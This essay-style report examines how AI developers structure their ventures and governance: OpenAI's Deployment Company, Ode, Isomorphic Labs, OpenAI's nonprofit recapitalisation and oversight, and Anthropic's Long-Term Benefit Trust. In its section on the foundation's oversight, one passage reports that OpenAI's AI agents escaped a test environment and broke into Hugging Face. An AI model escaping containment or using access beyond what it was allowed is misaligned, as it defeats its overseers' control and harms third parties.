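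Ode had about 100 engineers when it launched in July. In August it bought a consultancy, its first acquisition since the launch, according to Hornstein in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*. These are signs of expansion, but they don't show how many customers have working systems or whether the projects make money.

Anthropic has since planned a second company of the same kind. In October the Financial Times reported that it was setting up a European consultancy with Hg, a London private equity firm (cited in Stanciuc, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*, 2026). The consultancy would be independent, have hubs in London and Berlin, and open by the end of 2026, according to *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (The News International, 2026). It would mainly serve software companies and similar businesses.

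### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs grew out of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing the protein's shape helps chemists judge which molecules might fit. Alphabet launched the company in November 2021 with Demis Hassabis, who also ran DeepMind, as chief executive. He still leads Isomorphic, although he stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026. Max Jaderberg became Isomorphic's president in January 2026.

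Isomorphic Labs (2026) quoted Hassabis in November as saying the company's founders believed that scientists could understand and model biology at the level of molecules, and that AI could greatly speed up the work. This is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't explain why a separate company should do it, since DeepMind had already developed AlphaFold 2 without one.

The company's business is a better explanation. Isomorphic designs drugs for large pharmaceutical companies and also develops its own, mainly for cancer and immune disorders. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront in January 2024 and may owe up to $1.7 billion more if the work succeeds, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Novartis also signed in January 2024 and added up to three research programmes a year later. Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026. To develop its own drugs, Isomorphic has to pay for laboratory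 tests and clinical trials and wait years before it can sell them.

Isomorphic had no outside investors for more than three years. It then raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. The last two rounds came within six months of each other (Taylor, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, 2026). *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) puts the total for the three rounds at $7.7 billion. That total combines outside money with money from Alphabet and GV, one of Alphabet's investment funds, which both took part in each round. Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much of the company the new investors bought.

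In May Isomorphic Labs (2026) said it would use the money to develop its drug-design software, hire staff and move its drugs towards clinical trials. Hassabis said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound", but the evidence for that is still limited. Isomorphic reported that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how a molecule attaches to a protein in the hardest cases, but no independent group had replicated the result when The Pharma Letter published its profile. No patient had taken one of its drugs either. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) reported that Hassabis had aimed to start trials by the end of 2025 and that the company later moved the date to the end of 2026.

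### Control, money, staff and models

| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Ode with Anthropic | Isomorphic Labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls it | OpenAI, which owns a majority | Not public; three partners reportedly paid equal amounts | Alphabet |
| Who pays | Nineteen partners, and reportedly $500 million from OpenAI | Anthropic and investment firms, about $1.5 billion in total | Alphabet, outside investors since 2025, and drug companies through research contracts |
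| Where the staff come from | Tomoro and Northslope, plus engineers on loan from OpenAI | Fractional AI, plus embedded Anthropic engineers | Its own AI researchers and drug designers; Hassabis also chairs Google DeepMind |
| Which models it uses | OpenAI's, with early knowledge of new abilities | Claude first, and competitors' models where Claude doesn't suit | Its own design software; it presented AlphaFold 3 jointly with Google DeepMind |

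The two services firms rely on their labs every day for current models and for engineers who know what is coming next. Isomorphic has developed more of its own technology. Its design software predicts where a molecule might fit and also estimates how tightly it will bind, which helps chemists decide which candidates are worth expensive laboratory tests.

### Do the terms fit the reasons?

OpenAI gave focus as its reason for creating the Deployment Company. The new company has its own money and a growing staff, and installing software in a bank is different work from training a model. But focus doesn't require outside shareholders, and OpenAI already had a deployment team of over a hundred people. Some of that team are now on loan to the new company, and OpenAI can recall them.

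Outside shareholders can bring customers that an internal team would have to find. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. A private equity firm often controls the companies it has invested in, so it can press their managers to try a supplier. If it also owns a stake in the supplier, it may profit both when the supplier grows and when its other companies become more efficient. Grossman and Hart's theory suggests why a stake might work better than a sales contract. No contract can specify how hard an investor should push its companies to adopt AI, but owning shares in the supplier gives the investor a reason to push.

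Access to customers explains Ode especially well, because its backers said so openly. Their joint release described the initial customers as both the investors' own portfolio companies and independent businesses. Patrick Healy, the chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, said the near-term value to his firm's companies was "substantial". The plan with Hg also suggests that Anthropic wanted access to customers. If it had only wanted a focused services business, Ode could have opened offices in London and Berlin, whereas a new partner brings different companies and contacts. The plan is not conclusive evidence, because Anthropic may also have wanted a firm with local knowledge of Europe.

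The case is weaker for the Deployment Company. In July it was prioritizing OpenAI's existing customers over companies its investors owned, although some businesses could be both. The reported return also reduces the investors' incentive to find customers. A partner guaranteed 17.5 percent earns that much even if it introduces no customers, and it gains nothing from further sales once profits reach the cap. It would still have a reason to help if it doubted that the company could pay the guarantee.

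A shortage of money explains little in either case. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion at the time. At that valuation, OpenAI could have raised $4 billion by selling less than half a percent of itself, without promising anyone a return. If the report of a guaranteed return is right, OpenAI chose an expensive source of money, presumably because the partners offered something else too. Anthropic's partners put about $1.2 billion into Ode, which is little compared with what Anthropic spends on computing.

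OpenAI controls the Deployment Company, so it must consolidate the company's results, including salaries. This is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's argument that the company offers an accounting benefit by building a large workforce without OpenAI absorbing the cost in its own results. If the partners have a guaranteed return, they may also bear little of any loss. Consolidation reportedly deterred OpenAI from its robotics plan but did not stop it from creating the Deployment Company, so keeping losses out of its accounts was probably not the main aim.

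If Anthropic really owns about a fifth of Ode, it could have a better chance of keeping Ode's costs out of its own operating results. Accountants would still have to consider whether supplying models and engineers gives Anthropic power over Ode beyond its voting rights.

Ode also looks somewhat more neutral than the Deployment Company. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ode calls its approach "Claude-first" and will use competitors' models where Claude doesn't work. Tech Times reported that the Deployment Company builds exclusively on OpenAI's models. But Ode has Anthropic in its name and Anthropic's engineers on its projects, and its core team gave up a partnership with OpenAI. How often Ode installs another developer's model would be a better test of its neutrality.

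Axios gives another motive, which neither company states. As the leading models become more alike, a developer finds it harder to win customers on quality alone, and engineers who help customers use the models give it another advantage. The Decoder calls the Deployment Company an answer to the coming commoditisation of AI models, in which buyers treat competing models as interchangeable. A bank that has rebuilt its credit process around OpenAI's models, for example, would find it costly to switch. This motive explains why OpenAI wants to do deployment work, but not why it formed a separate company to do it, since an internal team would bring the same advantage.

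For Isomorphic, focus is a more convincing reason. Drug discovery needs chemists, laboratories and clinical trials, and its customers and regulators differ from those of a search engine or a chatbot. Hansmann and Kraakman expect separation to be most useful under these conditions. A drug company can assess Isomorphic's prospects without understanding Google's advertising business. Isomorphic can't have needed outside capital immediately in 2021, because Alphabet supported it for more than three years before letting other investors in. Outside capital became more important as the drugs approached trials, where failures are expensive and outsiders can share the cost.

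Being separate from Google might also have helped Isomorphic win contracts. Drug companies guard their research targets, and Eli Lilly and Novartis haven't disclosed the ones they gave to Isomorphic. They might trust a separate company with that information more readily than they would trust Google. The strength of this motive depends on whether their contracts keep the data from the rest of Alphabet.

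### Objections from consultancies and critics

Consultancies and systems integrators, which connect a company's software and equipment, earn much of their income from the work that the new services firms want. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* that businesses spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. He argues that Anthropic's venture can undercut traditional consultants because it combines the engineering with ownership of the model.

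Investors seemed to share the concern. Tech Times reported that shares of the Indian technology services companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services each fell by about 3.5 percent the day after OpenAI launched the new company. The launch may have contributed, but an index of Indian technology companies had been falling since December 2024 and was more than 40 percent below its peak, with most of that decline coming before the launch.

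McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company invested in a company that may take their customers. Tech Times, citing Axios, offered a generous interpretation, that the firms gain early insight into OpenAI's product plans, and a harsher one, that OpenAI persuaded them to pay for their own replacement. The consultancies may also expect AI developers to enter the business anyway and prefer to own part of the competition.

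Anthropic responded to such worries in its first announcement. It said that the new firm would serve mid-sized businesses, that Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and similar firms would continue to lead its work with the largest companies, and that it was still investing in those partnerships. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said the venture would help relieve a shortage of skilled engineers, which implies there is enough work for everyone. But Taylor has said it is easy to imagine Ode becoming a trillion-dollar company, and a firm with that ambition may before long compete for the largest customers too.

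OpenAI made no similar promise to stay away from large companies. It said the Deployment Company would work alongside OpenAI's existing consulting partners, and it has put $150 million into a partner network that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. These payments give consultancies a reason to keep selling OpenAI's products, but they don't prevent the Deployment Company from competing with them for contracts.

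Other critics doubt that the work will be profitable enough. A developer can sell the same model to thousands of customers, whereas each installation takes skilled engineers' time. The Next Web warned that the Deployment Company could end up with the economics of a consultancy such as Accenture, and cited unnamed analysts who expect it to employ 2,000 to 4,000 engineers within three years. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that customers had asked for help in getting from trials to working systems, which addresses whether there is demand but doesn't show that the work will be profitable. Ode's backers say that it relies on small teams of senior engineers instead of a large workforce. A Blackstone executive compared these teams to special forces. Small teams keep costs down, but Ode will still need to hire more engineers to serve more customers unless the engineers' work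 becomes easier to reuse.

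## OpenAI's charters, agreements with regulators and trial evidence

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its founders later set up a business under it. Outsiders can check OpenAI's stated reasons for this structure more easily than they can check most other AI developers' reasons for theirs. Two state attorneys general reviewed the structure and published the terms they obtained, and a lawsuit between the founders made some of their private emails and notes public.

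### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI, Inc.'s founders filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and OpenAI (2017) included the certificate in its charity registration in California. The certificate made it a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which a coalition of critics published in April 2025, OpenAI's articles give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity and exclude "the private gain of any person".

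A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it has to rely mainly on donations and loans. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). But OpenAI listed $51 million in expenses for 2018 alone, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2019 OpenAI announced a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners supply money or work and share the profits but don't manage it. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners.

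OpenAI also limited how much each investor could earn. Its 2019 announcement capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and the company expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. For example, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. Very few start-ups return 100 times an investment, so the cap would cost investors little unless AGI made the company enormously profitable.

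OpenAI later replaced the partnership with a longer chain of companies. The nonprofit owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the entities below it. The nonprofit, employees and investors held their financial interests through a holding company. That holding company owned most of OpenAI Global LLC, the capped-profit business, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled the business, even though the nonprofit's stake was reportedly only about 2 percent in 2023.

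Not For Private Gain pointed out in a second letter that the capped-profit business's operating agreement put the mission before profit. But most of the work moved into that business. The nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million in 2019, the year the for-profit company was formed. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are poorly suited to judging a charity like this, because its main contribution to the mission might be the product its business develops.

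### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed creating a new public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's power over the company.

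Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already started a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Jennings hired independent lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

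The open letter argued to the attorneys general that the plan was unlawful because control over how AGI is developed was part of the charitable purpose, so the nonprofit's directors couldn't properly give it up. Doing so would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers that the certificate grants. On this view, even a very high price for the nonprofit's control would not have made the transaction lawful, because money for schools and hospitals does not give the public a say in how AGI is built.

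On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary stock would replace the capped profits. OpenAI said that caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes a monopoly on AGI less likely, but it also makes profits less likely to reach the caps. It is therefore a better argument that the caps had become unimportant than that OpenAI needed to remove them. Investors who expected very large profits would have had a stronger reason to want the caps removed.

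Accounts of why OpenAI changed its mind are fairly consistent. In a letter to Bonta ten days later, OpenAI (2025) said that its board had decided after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states.

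OpenAI's managers may also have wanted to keep the nonprofit in control because it could help them block a takeover. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile bid by Musk. Such rights could serve the nonprofit's mission, but Not For Private Gain, which cites the report, warns that they would mainly protect the nonprofit's directors from large shareholders if most of those directors are loyal to the company.

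### The powers the foundation kept

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, its exchange of old financial interests for new shares, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Neither attorney general formally approved the transaction. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta agreed not to object in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), provided that the information OpenAI had supplied was complete and accurate.

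The foundation's main power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or, with a few exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. It also needs approval for any change to its certificate or bylaws that would particularly harm the Class N holder. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

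Shareholders can also remove directors, although some reports described the foundation's power to do so as exclusive. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate that shareholders can do this by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the foundation, with 26 percent, would need support from shareholders with another 7 or 8 percent to block such a vote. If new share issues reduced its stake to 20 percent, it would need allies with more than 13 percent. The foundation could appoint a replacement for any director removed, but shareholders could still put pressure on a director who put the mission ahead of their returns.

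On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests. This rule also covers the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, can't be a director of OpenAI Group, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

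For other decisions, the directors have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Prices, acquisitions and lobbying fall outside the rule unless they count as safety and security issues, and the public doesn't know how OpenAI defines that term. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 describes the committee's authority, and a contract between the foundation and OpenAI Group gives it "an effective approval right" over safety decisions. OpenAI has published neither document.

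The agreement also addresses the foundation's dependence on the company by requiring OpenAI Group to give the foundation staff, research, models and other support free of charge if it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two boards disagree about what the foundation needs, the foundation's board decides. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this power to decide is a residual right. It is useful only if the foundation's directors ask for something the company doesn't want to provide.

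California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change of the company's mission or a reduction of its Class N rights. This gives Bonta time to go to court, but the agreement doesn't give him a veto. OpenAI Group must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

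Both agreements refer to the OpenAI Charter of 2018, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. In the California agreement, OpenAI Group agrees to publish the Charter, which describes its principles for carrying out the mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

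The comparison below follows Not For Private Gain's analysis of the three structures.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety decisions |
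| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's management of the business | Almost none over the business | Through the foundation's powers and the agreements |
| Nonprofit decides what happens to AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety powers and choice of directors |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

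### Ownership and Microsoft's rights

Whether the foundation got a good deal when it gave up the profit caps depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. The foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion. Under the old terms, the foundation had a much smaller stake but would have received all profits above the caps.

OpenAI has not disclosed the total of all the caps. If it had been $1 trillion, for example, then once the other owners had received that amount, every further dollar would have gone to the nonprofit. This example leaves out later share issues and the foundation's right to additional shares.

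| Total value distributed | Nonprofit's share on the old terms | Foundation's share at 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

In this example, the new terms are better for the foundation up to about $1.35 trillion and worse above that. The foundation traded a claim on extreme returns for a larger share of more ordinary ones. This makes its income more certain, but the original cap was meant to give the public most of the profit if AGI concentrated vast wealth in one company.

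The right to more shares restores some of that claim. OpenAI describes it as a warrant that gives the foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The company hasn't disclosed the number of shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a financial reason to favor speed over caution. That concern depends partly on the terms. If only the price after 15 years counts, the warrant rewards lasting value and gives little reason to rush a particular release. The incentive to hurry is stronger if the price can reach the target at any time within the 15 years.

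Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, which left about 47 percent for employees and other investors. Before the deal, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to commercialise it. Not For Private Gain reports that this exclusion is gone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI has been verified, whichever comes first. Its wider access to the technology ends in 2032, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

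Microsoft made concessions too. It gave up its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. These terms show that a company can gain lasting influence over a lab through contracts, without appointing any directors.

### What the foundation has pledged and spent

The foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had about $167 billion, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot quoted. About $140.2 billion of this was equity in OpenAI Group and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. It became the largest American charity by estimated assets, but the value of almost all its assets depends on the success of the company it is supposed to oversee.

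The OpenAI Foundation's past grants were small. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, mostly through a $50 million initiative for community groups.

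When the recapitalisation closed, the foundation pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical work on reducing AI's risks, but didn't say when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). The one-year pledge therefore looks on track, but payments so far are at most a few percent of the $25 billion.

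A billion dollars is about 0.6 percent of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent a year, which would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, and a charity whose wealth consists of unlisted shares can't raise cash as easily as one with an ordinary portfolio. If it sold shares, it would also lose votes that help protect the directors it appoints from removal by other shareholders.

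Critics also ask whether the foundation pays for things the company would have paid for anyway. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain (2026) observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their ordinary businesses. If the programme also helps OpenAI's reputation with politicians and customers, the foundation may be bearing a cost that OpenAI's competitors charge to their shareholders.

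### What the founders wrote in private

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft also became a defendant. He accused them of "stealing a charity". The litigation put many of the founders' messages on the record, and OpenAI published others in its defence.

The private messages and the public statements match most closely on money. When the founders launched OpenAI in December 2015, they said publicly that it had no need to make a financial return. But Musk had suggested in an email the month before that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it might be better. During 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit company as a way to pay for computing. In December 2018 Musk wrote to the others that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. Three months later,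 OpenAI publicly explained that it was creating the capped-profit partnership because it needed billions. By then all sides had been saying privately for some time that donations wouldn't be enough.

At trial, OpenAI's lawyers repeated that advanced AI requires vast funding and argued that there was no binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). The emails support the claim about funding but don't settle whether there was a binding agreement, because people can agree that a charity needs money and still disagree about whether they promised to keep it a charity.

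The private discussions focused on control much more than the announcements did. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would at first clearly control the proposed for-profit company, though he expected this to change quickly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied for himself and Brockman that the proposed structure could end with Musk in absolute control of AGI. In the same email, he told Altman that they didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying, and Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

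International Business Times reports that in early 2018 Musk proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI with Tesla, his car company. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever rejected the proposal. OpenAI's 2019 announcement presented nonprofit control as a safeguard for the mission. It may have served that purpose, but the emails show that it also settled a dispute in which none of the other founders would accept Musk's control and two of them had doubts about Altman.

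In arguing publicly for the new company, OpenAI said little about personal gain beyond promising to limit it. But in private notes from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The judge quoted the notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. After a meeting with Musk in November 2017, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk by converting it without him, and that claiming to be committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they formed a for-profit company three months later.

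These diary entries are damaging but limited evidence. Each records what one person thought on one day, and OpenAI formed the partnership more than a year later, with the nonprofit still in control. A person can also want to become rich and still believe in a mission. The entries do show that at least one founder considered his own wealth while deciding on the structure, which OpenAI's announcements did not reveal.

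The collection as a whole may mislead readers because litigants choose what to show. Musk's lawyers selected passages that supported a story of betrayal. OpenAI published the emails in which Musk asked for control, and complained that his lawyers had taken Brockman's notes out of context. Depositions are also selective, because witnesses answer only the questions lawyers ask. Lawyers questioned Sutskever at length about a memo on Altman's honesty that he had prepared for the board before it dismissed Altman in November 2023. That dispute came several years after the founders created the for-profit company and is a separate matter from their reasons for creating it. The collection also lacks any conversations that nobody wrote down.

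The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 recapitalisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found unanimously, in under two hours, that he had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors concluded that any harm had occurred before those periods began. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

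The verdict leaves OpenAI's structure in place for now, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court. An xAI appeal to the same court concerns a separate dispute over trade secrets, though headlines have sometimes confused the two.

### Whether the foundation's control is real

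When the deal closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some evidence has emerged since. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company hadn't resisted. He was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work, and Not For Private Gain notes that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers.

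The overlap between the two boards is a harder criticism to answer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time that the boards were virtually identical and that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. To replace the company's directors, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote themselves out. California gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment means that two of the foundation's eleven directors sit only on its board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which grades the company on its first year under the agreements.

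Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board. Directors who serve on both boards know what the subsidiary is planning, whereas outsiders might learn of a risky release only after it happened. But an ordinary parent and its subsidiary are both run for profit, while OpenAI's directors must consider investors' returns in one role and serve only the mission in the other. California's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties, which OpenAI's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

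Some directors also have financial interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. According to the *Report Card*, documents from the Musk trial showed that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI partner. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes alone don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or chose the wrong supplier, but they make it more important that disinterested directors approve such contracts. The public doesn't know whether they did.

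The foundation also seems to have few people doing oversight. In September, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the safety committee, whose members work part-time, had dedicated staff, although the foundation had hired people to run its grants. When asked at trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, which the agreements don't require the foundation to do, but his description leaves out the foundation's power to overrule the company on safety.

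In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee the company's investigation, and California's attorney general is also investigating. Nobody outside the company knows whether employees had told the committee about earlier warning signs. That information would show whether the committee's oversight extends to day-to-day decisions.

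OpenAI answers its critics mainly by saying that its structure will stay the same. In May 2025 it said that it was a nonprofit that controls a for-profit and would remain one. The regulators make a stronger case because they compare the outcome with what OpenAI had proposed. Jennings said that the deal made safety and security a priority and kept the nonprofit in charge, and the Delaware Department of Justice listed specific powers that the December 2024 plan would have removed. Regulators who negotiate a settlement have a reason to praise it, but Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring throughout, also called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

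The critics' case is stronger when they compare the outcome with the structure before 2025. The nonprofit then managed the whole business under a duty to put the mission first, and it was to decide what happened to AGI. It now chooses the directors and can intervene on safety. The *Report Card* adds that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement. However, California's agreement keeps the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring.

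A stock-market listing would strain the arrangement further by bringing in new shareholders and probably diluting the foundation's 26 percent stake. The Class N shares would remain in place unless the foundation's board agreed to give them up or weaken them, and it would have to notify California three weeks before agreeing. Nine of the board's eleven members are currently also directors of the company that wants to list.

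## Anthropic's charter and prospectus

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME. They left around the end of 2020 because of disagreements over OpenAI's direction on AI safety, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a short profile for investors. In 2021 they founded Anthropic as a single public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it. Anthropic later added a trust, a fund for public benefit, and a company that holds the founders' special share.

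### One company with a public purpose

Venture capitalists usually advise founders to save their inventiveness for the product and keep the company's structure conventional. Amodei told TIME that markets handle many things well but leave out some harms to other people, known as externalities. His examples were AI models that act on their own, threats to national security and economic upheaval. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, described a more practical conflict. A developer gains from having the best model on the market for longer, but longer testing can make its researchers more confident that the model is safe. The founders did not want anyone to push them into launching a model before they were sure it was safe.

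Amodei and Israel gave these reasons in 2024, three years after Anthropic's founding and six months after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. That crisis made Anthropic's choices look wise, so the interviews are weaker evidence of what its founders thought in 2021 than the emails from the Musk trial are of what OpenAI's founders thought.

The legal form also gives only limited protection. Israel called it "a flexibility, not a mandate". It makes it harder for shareholders to sue the directors for delaying a model for safety, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue them for releasing one too early.

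### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A public benefit corporation's shareholders can still choose its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this corporate form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a purpose trust under Delaware law, so the trustees must pursue a stated purpose instead of looking after named beneficiaries.

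The trust started with one of five board seats and gained the right to more as Anthropic raised money. TIME reported in May 2024 that the trust would have two seats by July and three, a majority, by November. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, resigned before joining the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

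In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke formerly chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Unlike Christiano, none of the four is known mainly for AI safety research, although trustees who choose directors may need judgment about people more than technical knowledge.

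The trustees have also been slow to use their main power, which is to elect directors. Jay Kreps, the first director they elected, resigned in May 2026, and they had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). His resignation left the board with three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break ties. For more than four months, the trust therefore lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

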